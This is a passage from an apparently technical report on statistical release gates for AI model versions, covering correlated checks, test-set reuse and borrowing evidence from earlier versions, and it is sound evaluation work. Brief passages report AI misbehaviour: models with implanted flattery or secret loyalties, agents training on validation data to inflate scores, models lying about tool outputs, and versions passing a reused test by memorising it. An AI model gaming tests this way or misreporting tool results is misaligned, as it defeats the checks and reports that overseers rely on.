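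If candidates must pass every check, adding checks also raises the precision, as close to 100% as the developer wants, but the share of acceptable candidates that clear the gate falls towards zero. A developer that cared only about precision would therefore end up rejecting almost every candidate. Pollanen recommends setting a precision target and choosing the most lenient gate that meets it, because that gate lets through the largest share of acceptable candidates.

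The table shows what a 99% target requires with 30% misses, 5% false alarms and 100 unacceptable candidates for each acceptable one.

| Correlation ρ | Checks needed if all must pass | Acceptable candidates kept | Most lenient gate with 80 checks | Acceptable candidates kept |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8 | 66% | 41 of 80 | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% | 64 of 80 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% | 80 of 80 | 28% |
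| 0.5 | 5,182 | 9.7% | none | – |

When checks are independent, a gate with many checks can allow many failures and still meet the target. At a correlation of 0.3, an 80-check gate meets the target only if candidates must pass every check, and it then rejects 72% of acceptable candidates.

For a fixed number of checks, correlation makes both acceptable and unacceptable candidates more likely to pass every check. An acceptable candidate passes all 20 checks 36% of the time if they are independent and 56% of the time if their correlation is 0.3, because the false alarms are concentrated in fewer candidates. But an unacceptable candidate's chance of passing all 20 rises from 3.5 in 100 billion to about 1 in 1,000, which reduces the precision to 86%.

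Correlation changes the two probabilities by such different amounts that a single "effective number of checks" generally cannot describe both. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found a similar problem with a panel of 32 AI judges. The panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 human labels per item when measured by its error in estimating how people's opinions were divided, but 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by the diversity of its errors.

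The developer in the running example probably has fewer than 100 unacceptable candidates for each acceptable one. If half its candidates were unacceptable and the correlation were 0.3, an 18-of-20 gate would approve 87% of acceptable candidates and 0.86% of unacceptable ones, giving 99% precision. But 0.86% exceeds the 0.19% allowed per version when the developer divides a 5% error budget equally among 26 versions. Only the gate that requires all 20 passes stays within that limit, and it rejects 45% of acceptable candidates.

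### A decision on 500 checkpoints

In Pollanen's example, a training run has produced 500 *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training. About 2% meet the requirement, so 10 are acceptable and 490 are not. The developer has 12 checks with the same error rates as before and assumes the correlation between them is 0.2. The table shows the results if the true correlation is 0.2, as assumed, and if it is 0.4.

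| Passes required | Precision, ρ = 0.2 | Acceptable kept, ρ = 0.2 | Expected false releases, ρ = 0.2 | Precision, ρ = 0.4 | Acceptable kept, ρ = 0.4 | Expected false releases, ρ = 0.4 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 of 12 | 0.569 | 95% | 7.2 | 0.265 | 93% | 25.7 |
| 11 of 12 | 0.792 | 86% | 2.3 | 0.402 | 86% | 12.8 |
| 12 of 12 | 0.937 | 62% | 0.4 | 0.616 | 69% | 4.3 |

No gate reaches 99% precision, even if the guessed correlation is right. The strictest gate comes closest, at 93.7%, but if the correlation is actually 0.4, its precision falls to 61.6% and its expected number of false releases rises from 0.4 to 4.3. This drop of 32 percentage points is about twice the drop from requiring one fewer pass. The number of checks needed for 99% precision is even more sensitive to the correlation, rising from 22 at a correlation of 0.2 to 216 at 0.4.

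Checkpoints from one run may also pass or fail together. With a correlation of 0.2 between checks, the probability that at least one of the ten acceptable checkpoints clears all 12 checks is 99.99% if the checkpoints' results are independent of each other. If all ten always get the same results, the probability is 62%.

### How related real checks are

Pollanen chose these correlations for illustration and did not measure them on real checks. Other researchers have measured how benchmark results vary together, and they point to the grader as an important shared component.

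Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, graded 13 open models' replies to the prompts from five safety benchmarks, using every benchmark's scoring method on each set of replies. The share of replies graded unsafe varied more when the scoring method changed (a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points) than when the prompts changed (9.9 points). They call this difference suggestive because the sample of models is small. One scoring method graded 97% of the replies to its own benchmark's prompts as unsafe, while the other four graded between 12% and 45% of the same replies as unsafe.

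Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal rank models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge predicted how similarly they ranked models better than whether they covered the same subject. Two checks on different subjects may therefore provide less independent evidence than they seem to if an AI judge grades both.

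Even unanimous judges can be wrong fairly often. When the nine AI judges in Kohli's main experiment all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

None of these figures estimates ρ, the correlation between checks among candidates of a single class. Measuring correlation across a mix of good and bad models can overstate the correlation among bad models alone, because the models differ in overall quality. A low correlation is not reassuring either, because the checks may just measure different things. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), for example, reports a median correlation of only 0.22 between agent-safety benchmarks, which could have this explanation.

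### Requirements that cannot offset one another

The model treats all the checks as noisy measurements of a single criterion. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that a single factor fitted the results of eight safety benchmarks poorly, explaining 47% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 77%. Models that scored higher on two benchmarks for refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on a benchmark for answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

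A model that refuses everything would pass every check for harmful answers. If a gate had 18 such checks and two for needless refusals, that model would pass under an 18-of-20 rule. Pollanen therefore restricts *r*-of-*k* rules to checks that measure the same criterion. Mandatory requirements need separate checks that every candidate must pass.

### Faults that every check misses

The results also depend heavily on the assumption that θ is normally distributed. Banks use the same kind of model to estimate how many borrowers will default together. Babbs and Johnson (1999), in *Severe loss probabilities in portfolio credit risk models*, considered 1,000 loans, each with a 5% chance of default and a correlation of 0.077 between any two. Under three standard models, the chance that at least half default was between 0.04% and 0.11%. Another distribution with the same default rate and correlation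 could raise it to 1.5%.

The same can happen with 20 checks, a miss rate of 30% and ρ = 0.3. Suppose 7.2% of unacceptable candidates have a fault that no check can detect, and the rest pass each check about 24.6% of the time, independently of the other checks. Each check still misses 30% of unacceptable candidates, and the correlation between the results of any two checks is unchanged. But an unacceptable candidate now passes all 20 checks 7.2% of the time instead of 0.09%. With 100 unacceptable candidates for each acceptable one, this cuts the precision from 86% to 7%. A developer that measured only the miss rates and the correlations between pairs of checks could not tell these two cases apart.

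When the testing software might be faulty, additional passes can even reduce confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows the same effect in police line-ups. It assumes that 1% of line-ups are biased, and that in those each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Starting from even odds of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few witnesses, each further identification lowers that probability, because it makes it more likely that the line-up was biased.

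Suppose a gate's checks are otherwise independent, but in 1 of every 1,000 evaluations a software error makes all of them report a pass. In Pollanen's 100-to-1 pool, eight checks then give a precision of 86% instead of 99%. Adding more checks lowers the precision, to about 6% with 100 checks, because most versions that pass all 100 would do so because of the software error. Pollanen's proof that enough checks can reach any target precision below 100% doesn't cover this case. The developer can look for such errors by regularly running the gate on a version that should fail.

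Negative correlation between misses makes a set of checks stronger, because a fault that one check misses is then more likely to be caught by another. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes the same effect in medicine. Doctors who treat a patient as ill when either of two tests is positive detect more illness if the tests tend to miss different patients.

### A certificate from labelled candidates

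Pollanen also gives a method that avoids the normal distribution and the need to estimate ρ. The developer runs the gate on candidates already known to be acceptable or unacceptable:

1. Before seeing the results, fix the checks, their pass marks and a shortlist of *J* gates, such as 15 of 20 and 16 of 20.
2. For each gate, compute an exact binomial upper bound *U* on the chance that an unacceptable candidate clears it, and a lower bound *L* on the chance that an acceptable one does.
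3. Allow each bound an error probability of δ/(2*J*). By the union bound, all 2*J* bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Choose the most lenient gate for which *L*/(*L* + Ω*U*) meets the precision target.

The guarantee still holds after the choice in step 4 because the bounds hold for every gate on the shortlist at once. Pollanen describes this as a simple case of the principle in *Learn then Test* (2021). The guarantee covers a candidate drawn before testing, but not the highest-scoring candidate chosen afterwards from those that passed the gate.

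The method needs a lot of data. Suppose δ is 5%, the shortlist has 20 gates, the target is 99%, *L* is 0.30, and there are 100 unacceptable candidates for each acceptable one. The upper bound *U* must then be at most about 3 in 100,000. To establish that bound, the developer needs to test about 221,000 unacceptable candidates, even if none of them clears the gate. If only half the candidates in the pool were unacceptable, the number would fall to about 2,200, still far more than a developer with 26 versions a year could collect.

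The binomial bounds require independent candidates that are representative of those the gate will face. Hundreds of checkpoints saved from one training run do not meet this requirement because they share data and faults, as successive versions do. If the gate's results on any two of them had a correlation of 0.5, the 490 unacceptable checkpoints would count as only about two independent ones.

### What a handful of known bad versions can show

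A developer with five versions that it knows to be bad, perhaps because their faults appeared after release, could try to estimate ρ from the number of checks each version passes. Düllmann and Scheule (2003), in *Asset Correlation of German Corporate Obligors*, tested this kind of estimate on simulated loans, using the same one-factor model. Each simulated year corresponds to a bad version, and that year's 1,000 borrowers correspond to its checks.

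With five years of data and a true correlation of 0.098, the estimate's standard error was 0.056, or 57% of the true value. On average, the estimates were also about 0.02 too low. Adding borrowers per year cannot make up for having so few years, because each year provides only one draw of the shared factor.

With five bad versions and a true correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 0.13 even with an unlimited number of checks. Two standard errors on either side give a range of roughly 0.04 to 0.56. Across that range, the number of checks needed in Pollanen's 99% example rises from about ten to more than 5,000.

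The developer could reduce the uncertainty by assuming that similar checks share the same parameters. Gordy and Heitfield (2010), in *Small-Sample Estimation of Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, found that such restrictions can make estimates much more precise and less biased. But *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools* (2017) shows that treating different borrowers as if they were alike leads to underestimating their correlation, no matter how many years of data are used. Making the same mistake with checks would make a gate look safer than it is.

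Unlabelled results cannot replace known bad versions. Medical statisticians can estimate the accuracy of tests without knowing who is ill, by modelling how the results overlap. But *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* explains that these estimates can be biased if the model ignores correlation between tests among patients with the same condition. To use this method on its checks, the developer would have to assume something about the correlation it wants to measure.

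Testing one fixed gate directly takes fewer versions than certifying a whole shortlist. Suppose half of all candidates are bad and the gate clears all 17 known good versions. If it also holds all five known bad ones, the certificate guarantees a precision of at least 61%, compared with 50% from releasing every candidate. To guarantee 90%, the gate would have to hold all of 40 independent bad versions.

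Developers can also make bad versions on purpose. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models trained from the same base model, four for each of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. For a gate that held back all 56, the upper bound on its chance of clearing a bad model would be 6.4% if the models counted as independent, but 23% if the four with each behaviour counted as one. As with other planted faults, these bounds may not hold for faults that arise naturally.

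Known bad models can still help a developer choose checks that miss different faults. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent look for the implanted behaviours, both with ordinary chat alone and with added summaries from Petri, a tool that runs longer test conversations. With the summaries, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but its successes on a behaviour concerning animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Across all behaviours, the agent did slightly worse with the summaries, so a developer that compared only the averages might have discarded a tool that was much better at finding one kind of fault.

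## Reuse of the same test set for many versions

An error budget works as calculated only if each version is tested on conversations that played no part in its development. Many developers instead run every version on the same stored test set, because good test items are expensive. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied 574 runs of one benchmark on a data-analysis agent at Meta as the agent changed. Choosing questions adaptively reproduced the full score best, with an average error of 1.03 percentage points from 200 questions, but they deployed fixed subsets, which were simpler to operate. Their comparison measures how closely a subset matches the full benchmark, so it would not detect an agent that had adapted to the benchmark.

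### How a test set wears out

Suppose the developer in the running example stores 9,150 test conversations and allows four failures. A candidate with twice the permitted failure rate fails in about 18 of the conversations. Engineers read those 18 and add training examples to correct the failures. If the correction works only for those conversations and close variants, the next version passes the stored test with no failures but still fails in about 2 of every 1,000 new conversations.

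Reusing a test set can cause *adaptive overfitting* even if the engineers never see the test conversations. Using only the number of failures, they may try several small changes and keep the version that fails least often. Part of that version's advantage is luck with these particular conversations, and the next round of changes builds on that version.

Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case of what can go wrong when a test set is reused. A version copies a valid analysis on every stored dataset but wrongly rejects the null hypothesis on all others, so it passes the benchmark even though its error rate on new data is 100%. A chatbot could similarly pass by giving a memorised safe reply to each stored conversation, even if it failed in every other one. In their continual validation, Sun and colleagues simulate fresh data for every version.

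*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar case with real models. A version of the small language model BART that was overfitted to the public test questions scored 92.0% on a large set of exam questions and 99.9% on a set of legal tasks, compared with 80.9% and 75.7% for the best models on the public leaderboard.

Test items can also leak into training data unintentionally. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines 20 benchmarks and finds that some base models reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the leaked items earn no credit, some models' scores fall substantially and their ranking changes. A private test set could leak in the same way if logs of test runs enter later training data.

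### Test conditions in ease.ml/ci

Software companies commonly use *continuous integration*, in which every code change triggers automatic tests. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues built what they believe was the first such system for machine learning, described in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019). The system passes or fails each new model and calculates how large the test set must be to support a planned number of reuses.

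The user writes conditions on three quantities: the new model's accuracy *n*, the old model's accuracy *o*, and the share *d* of predictions that differ between them. For example, *n* − *o* > 0.02 ± 0.01 requires a gain of more than two percentage points, estimated to within one point. The condition *d* < 0.1 ± 0.01 requires that fewer than 10% of predictions change, also estimated to within one point. The user also sets a reliability, such as 99.99%, and the number of models to be evaluated on the same test set, such as 32.

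When a confidence interval includes the limit, the result is unclear. Users can count it as a fail to avoid false passes, or as a pass to avoid false fails. Renggli and colleagues report that most users who set a minimum accuracy need to avoid false fails. In a safety gate, counting unclear results as passes would release every candidate for which the test set was too small to give a clear result.

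### How many labels reuse requires

The calculation starts from *Hoeffding's inequality*. For one model chosen without knowledge of the test set, the chance that measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy by more than ε is at most exp(−2*N*ε²), where *N* is the number of labelled items. Setting this equal to the permitted error probability δ gives

$$N=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, a single test needs about 46,000 labels.

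Now suppose the test set serves *H* models and the developers never see the results. The union bound gives each model a share δ/*H*, so

$$N=\frac{\ln(H/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

If developers learn each result before building the next model, that calculation no longer applies. The second model may depend on whether the first passed, so there are two possible second models, four possible third models, and fewer than 2^*H* possible models in all. Each history of passes and fails determines the next model without any other information from the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to every possible model separately. Dividing δ among all of them gives

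$$N=\frac{\ln(2^H/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}=\frac{H\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For *H* = 32 and δ = 0.0001, the logarithm rises from 12.7 to 31.4, so the test set needs about 2.5 times as many labels when results are visible. Each further reuse adds ln 2/(2ε²) labels, or about 3,470 at a tolerance of one percentage point. Collecting a new test set for each of the 32 models would take about 2 million labels, compared with 157,000 for the reused set.

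The table gives the label counts that Renggli and colleagues report for 32 models at 99.99% reliability.

| Condition | Tolerance | Results hidden from developers | Pass or fail shown each time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minimum accuracy | 5 points | 2,536 | 6,279 |
| Minimum accuracy | 1 point | 63,381 | 156,956 |
| Gain over the old model | 5 points | 10,696 | 25,668 |
| Gain over the old model | 1 point | 267,385 | 641,684 |
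| Gain over the old model, with at most 10% of predictions changed | 1 point | 29,000 | 67,000 |

The last row requires about a tenth as many labels as the row above it because similar models take fewer items to compare. When at most 10% of predictions change, *Bennett's inequality* gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's. The system first checks the share of changed predictions, which takes no labels, and then tests the gain.

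People also need to label only the items on which the two models disagree. Without allowing for reuse, Renggli and colleagues calculate that each new model needs 2,188 labels, or about three hours' work at five seconds per label. With an allowance for 32 visible results, each model would need about 6,700 labels (10% of the 67,000 items), although some would already exist from earlier comparisons.

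ease.ml/ci can also retire the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then every result has been a fail, so there is only one possible history, and the label count is the same as with hidden results. This works well when passes are rare, as with a condition that demands a gain of ten points. A developer that releases most of its candidates would need a new test set for almost every version.

### Limited and noisy feedback

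The count of possible models grows much faster if developers see exact scores, because each score can take thousands of values. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how to exploit this in a machine learning competition where the answers are hidden but every submission gets a score:

1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep the lists that score better than 50%.
3. Combine them by majority vote on each item.

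Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 test items and 400 random lists, the combined list would score about 57% on the test and 50% on new items. The inflation in the test score grows in proportion to √(*k*/*N*) for *k* submissions and *N* test items.

The Ladder algorithm addresses this problem by revealing a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old best score. Small random gains therefore reveal little about the test set. The error in the best score grows only as the cube root of log(*k*)/*N*, where *k* is the number of submissions and *N* is the size of the test set, even if participants try to cheat.

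The Ladder suits a contest for the best score better than it suits a release gate. A candidate that matches the version in service but doesn't beat it gets no score, so the Ladder cannot test for non-inferiority. The error bound is also far too wide for rare failures. With 26 submissions and 10,000 items, that cube root is about 0.07, or 70 times the ceiling in the running example. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. Several teams in one company would have the same effect if they compared their results.

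*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives an algorithm for a *reusable holdout*. When an analyst asks for a model's average result, the algorithm computes it on both the training data and a hidden set. If the two results are close, the analyst receives the training result and learns almost nothing about the hidden items. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, the analyst receives the hidden result with random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

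According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows with the square of the size of the hidden set. The noise is a bigger obstacle when failures are rare. It has to mask the effect of any single test item, but under the plan with 9,150 trials, a version passes with four failures and is held with five, so a single conversation can decide the outcome.

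### Approving modifications with reused data

Medical developers often have only a few hundred test cases, too few for the methods above. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) therefore reveal only whether each modification is approved, and look for a better way to divide the error budget among the possible histories of approvals and rejections.

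An equal division wastes most of the budget on histories that never occur. The method improves on it in three ways:

- The developer can give larger shares to the histories it considers likely, as long as it fixes the initial shares before testing starts.
- The method refunds the share of each approved modification, as an error budget with fresh data can.
- The thresholds take account of correlation. If two modifications make nearly the same predictions, a test set that happens to favour one will favour the other, so testing both adds less risk than testing two unrelated models.

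In the most powerful variant, the developer also writes down in advance how it would update the model if it never saw a test result. The closer the actual updates stay to that plan, the smaller the correction needed for adaptation to test results.

Feng and colleagues first simulated a developer that tried to overfit. The test set had 100 observations, the initial model was already the best possible, and the developer proposed 50 modifications. Testing each one at a 10% error rate led to the approval of at least one inferior model in 75% of simulations. By the end, the area under the curve, a standard measure of accuracy, appeared from the tests to have risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected methods kept the chance of any wrong approval to 10%.

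A second simulation used 800 observations and 15 tests. The developer retrained its model on new data, which usually improved it. Dividing the budget equally led to two approved modifications on average, compared with 4.5 with refunds and 5.5 with the variant that used an advance plan. The methods ranked in the same order on real data from intensive care patients, but the differences were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and slowly afterwards.

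*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to AI systems that propose their own changes. Its method, REUSE, also counts the possible histories, but it divides the budget according to how many changes have passed so far. Few histories contain only passes, so each of those gets a larger share. Under this division, a zero-failure test of the 26th version with a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 and a 5% budget would require about 16,100 conversations if all 25 earlier candidates had passed, and about 30,200 if 12 had.

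In experiments with REUSE, a small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest cover. All 200 rounds used the same stored test set. Up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted brought no real improvement, compared with none of those that REUSE accepted. Final accuracy under REUSE was within 0.04 points of the best alternatives, so the false acceptances did little lasting damage in this task.

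### Evidence that test sets last longer than theory predicts

Researchers reused popular image benchmarks for almost a decade and found little of the damage that the worst-case formulas allow. Another team built new test sets for two of these benchmarks. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation. Across 66 models tested on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, two models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. When models agree this much, the chance selection of test images raises or lowers their scores together, so trying many models gives fewer chances to find one that scores well only by luck.

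The ordinary union bound guarantees that 50,000 test images can measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, to within one percentage point. Accounting for similarity between the models raises that number about fourfold. When developers see each result, every further pass or fail doubles the number of possible models, so a fourfold increase allows only two more reuses. Under a stronger assumption, that all models get the easy images right and err independently on the rest, the limit rises to about 100 million. That would cover the 67 million possible versions in a year of 26 releases, provided all of them were as similar as the ImageNet models.

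Most work on language models in 2026 also suggests that reusing a test set causes little overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks, including language modelling and reward modelling, using repeated scores from one validation set. Scores on separate hidden data closely followed the validation scores in all eight tasks. Agents did just as well when they were told only whether each model beat the previous best.

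Bertran and colleagues attribute this to good strategies being simple. They summarised an agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens, too few to convey much about the peculiarities of a test set, and gave the summary to a new agent that had never seen the validation results. The new agent came within 5% of the original performance, or exceeded it, in 38 of 41 cases.

The protection disappeared when the researchers gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. Engineers have the same access if a release process shows them every failed test conversation, though they don't usually get the same instruction.

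In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models, including small language models on three tasks, and chose training settings such as the learning rate by their test results. This raised scores by a small but statistically significant amount, and the ranking of the models barely changed when all of them were tuned this way. However, they picked the best of 30 random settings, so no choice built on earlier results. The finding also concerns rankings, whereas a gate with a fixed ceiling needs the scores themselves to be accurate.

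None of these studies measured rare failures, for which a stored test set probably becomes unreliable much faster with reuse. A developer would have to memorise 500 answers to gain one percentage point on 50,000 images, but would typically have to correct only five conversations to get a version at the ceiling through the plan with 9,150 trials. Similarity between versions is also less informative for rare failures, because two unrelated versions that each fail once in 1,000 conversations agree on 99.8% of them.

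### Stored or new conversations

Counting possible histories also works for the running example. Dividing a 5% budget among 2^26 possible versions leaves less than one in a billion for each. A test that uses a stored set of about 56,400 conversations and allows up to 17 failures meets that limit, and a version that fails once in 5,000 conversations passes it 96% of the time. If each version is tested on new conversations instead, splitting the budget equally gives the same pass rate with 18,630 conversations per version.

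| Per year, for 26 versions | One stored set | New conversations each time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations to collect | 56,400 | 484,000 |
| Replies to generate and grade | 1,466,000 | 484,000 |

Reusing a test set reduces the work of collecting items but triples the grading. In ease.ml/ci, a label is the correct answer to an item, so the same label can be used to score every later model. A conversation has no single correct reply, and each version writes its own, so the grader must judge a new set of replies for every version. A developer that can draw conversations from live traffic should therefore use new ones. Reuse makes more sense for tasks that take experts days to write and that a program can check.

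The stored set's guarantee also holds only if engineers learn just whether each version passed or failed, so they cannot study the failures they need to fix. If each version is tested on new conversations instead, engineers can read every failure after the decision and then use those conversations for development, as ease.ml/ci does with retired test sets.

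## The previous version's record as evidence for the next

A developer proposing a new version already has test results for the old one, and often months of live use and the conversations from it. A gate that tests every version afresh doesn't use that record and needs 9,150 trials each time. The developer could instead count part of the old version's record towards the new one. How much it can safely count depends on how similar the two versions are, which differs from one kind of failure to another.

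### Bayesian borrowing

*Bayesian borrowing* uses the old version's results as the prior for the new version's failure rate. The usual prior for a rate is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* acts roughly as a count of failures and *b* as a count of successes. After *k* failures in *n* new trials, the distribution becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*).

Suppose the old version failed twice in 10,000 test conversations. The developer chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for that record, and the prior for the new version is

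$$p\sim\text{Beta}(1+2w,\;1+9{,}998w)$$

With *w* = 0, the developer ignores the old version's record and treats every failure rate as equally likely. It needs 2,994 new conversations without a failure to be 95% sure that the new version is below the ceiling of 1 in 1,000. This is almost exactly the number that the zero-failure plan requires. With *w* = 0.3, about 1,080 conversations without a failure are enough. With *w* = 1, the developer is more than 99% sure before running any test.

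The table shows a gate that runs 3,000 new conversations, then releases the version if its probability of exceeding the ceiling is at most 5%.

| Weight of the old record | Chance of exceeding the ceiling, before new tests | Failures allowed in 3,000 | Version failing 1 in 5,000 passes | Version failing 1 in 1,000 passes | Version failing 1 in 500 passes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0 | 55% | 5% | 0.2% |
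| 0.3 | 13% | 1 | 88% | 20% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 2 | 98% | 42% | 6% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 4 | almost 100% | 82% | 28% |

Borrowing from the previous version's record greatly reduces false holds, but it makes a version with a failure rate at the ceiling up to 16 times as likely to pass. The 5% in the release rule is a degree of belief, and its reliability depends on the assumption that the new version resembles the old one. The developer also has to decide how much weight to give the old record largely by judgement, because a handful of failures in each test provides little evidence of how similar the two versions' failure rates are.

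### When the new version has a new fault

The deployment study by Williams and colleagues includes a case where borrowing would have failed. It tracked how often models lied about tools, either by misstating a tool's output or by inventing one. GPT-5.2 did this in 65 of every 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 in 207. If this counted as a serious failure and the ceiling of 1 in 1,000 applied to replies, the new version would have violated the requirement even though the old one met it.

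At that rate, the researchers' roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 contain about 130 failures. Suppose a developer gave this record full weight and then tested GPT-5.4 on 9,150 conversations. It should expect 19 failures, far more than the four its usual plan allows. But the larger the old record, the less new failures raise the combined rate. Here that rate would be 149 in 209,150, or 0.71 per 1,000, and the developer would conclude with near certainty that the new version was below the ceiling.

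Giving the old record a lower weight reduces this problem but doesn't address its cause. A single beta distribution assumes one cluster of likely failure rates, but an update often leaves the rate roughly unchanged and occasionally makes it much worse. The developer can instead use a mixture of two priors. In the earlier example, it might put 90% on a prior based on the full old record and 10% on a prior for a new fault.

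The answer then depends on how often that fault would make the version fail. If the version would fail once in 500 conversations, about 1,400 conversations without a failure reduce the probability of the fault from 10% to 1%. If it would fail only slightly more than once in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,200 for the same reduction. The developer has no data on the failure rate of a fault it has not seen, so the verdict depends partly on the rate it assumes.

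### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down nuclear reactors, have the same difficulty. They may be able to defend one or two statements about a failure rate but not a whole prior distribution. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only those statements, and it uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the most pessimistic result (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

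Suppose the developer can defend only this belief: with probability θ, the new version fails at most once in 5,000 conversations. After *n* conversations without a failure, the worst prior puts all of θ at exactly 1 in 5,000, where a clean run is least likely for a good version. It puts the rest just above 1 in 1,000, where a clean run is most likely for a bad one. The developer's confidence that the version meets the ceiling is then at least

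$$\frac{\theta\,(0.9998)^n}{\theta\,(0.9998)^n+(1-\theta)(0.999)^n}$$

To reach 95% confidence, the developer needs 3,679 clean conversations if θ is 50%, 2,306 if it is 75%, and 934 if it is 90%. The first figure equals the minimum in Wald's test, which compares the same two failure rates. The reductions from that figure come entirely from the prior belief, so the developer needs good grounds for it. A year of sound releases is weak support for a θ of 90% if the versions are strongly correlated, because together they may provide only about as much evidence as two independent releases.

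A single failure reduces the method's worst-case confidence to zero. The belief allows the good version's failure rate to be exactly zero, and a failure rules that out, leaving only rates above the ceiling. To avoid this, the assessor must also justify a lower limit on the failure rate, which is easy to do for a language model because nobody expects one to be perfect.

Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. A developer therefore can't use one cautious prior for every requirement. If θ is 90% and the version has completed 3,000 conversations without a failure, the worst prior for the ceiling puts the doubtful 10% at a failure rate just above 1 in 1,000. For the claim that the next 1,000 conversations will also be free of failures, their formula puts that 10% at about 1 in 2,000, because a higher rate would probably have caused a failure already.

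### A replacement thought to be better

Developers usually release a version because they think it improves on the last one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how much that belief adds to the evidence for the new system's reliability. The assessor in the paper knows something about the old system's failure rate and has a stated level of confidence that the new system is no worse.

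In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the new system's expected failure rate is at worst 1.04 per 1,000. After 10,000 it is at worst 1.00. Further testing cannot lower this figure, because both beliefs allow equality and the worst prior therefore puts both systems' failure rates at exactly 1 in 1,000.

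To get below that limit, the assessor must say how likely the old version is to be much better than 1 in 1,000. A long live record can support a full distribution for the old version's rate. But Littlewood and colleagues prove that using this distribution as the prior for the new version gives an overly optimistic answer once tests succeed, even if the new version is certainly no worse.

Suppose the old version is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 conversations or 1 in 100. If the developer gives the new version the same prior, 1,000 conversations without a failure nearly rule out the higher rate. The expected failure rate is then about 1 in 10,000.

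Now suppose that in the bad case the new version fails once in 1,000 conversations, where the old one failed once in 100. The new version is never worse than the old one, but the improvement makes the bad case harder to detect, because a version that fails once in 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of passing the test. After the same clean run, the expected failure rate is about 1 in 2,800.

In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, the old system's expected rate is about 1 in 1,000 and the new system is certainly no worse. The table compares their worst case with the usual Bayesian update, which starts from the old system's distribution.

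| Tests without a failure | Expected failures per 100,000, old distribution as prior | Expected failures per 100,000, worst case |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 47 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 | 13.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

If the assessor is only 90% sure that the new system is no worse than the old one, and the distribution for the old system is nearly identical, the worst case never falls below about 10.5 per 100,000. With that much doubt, the method can require more testing than the classical formula, which ignores the old system. For one claim, it requires 100,000 clean tests instead of about 40,000.

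Littlewood and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and know of no assessment that has quantified this confidence. For AI models, 90% would be hard to defend. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, 13 were more common in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2, though some of the differences were tiny.

### Doubts about independent tests

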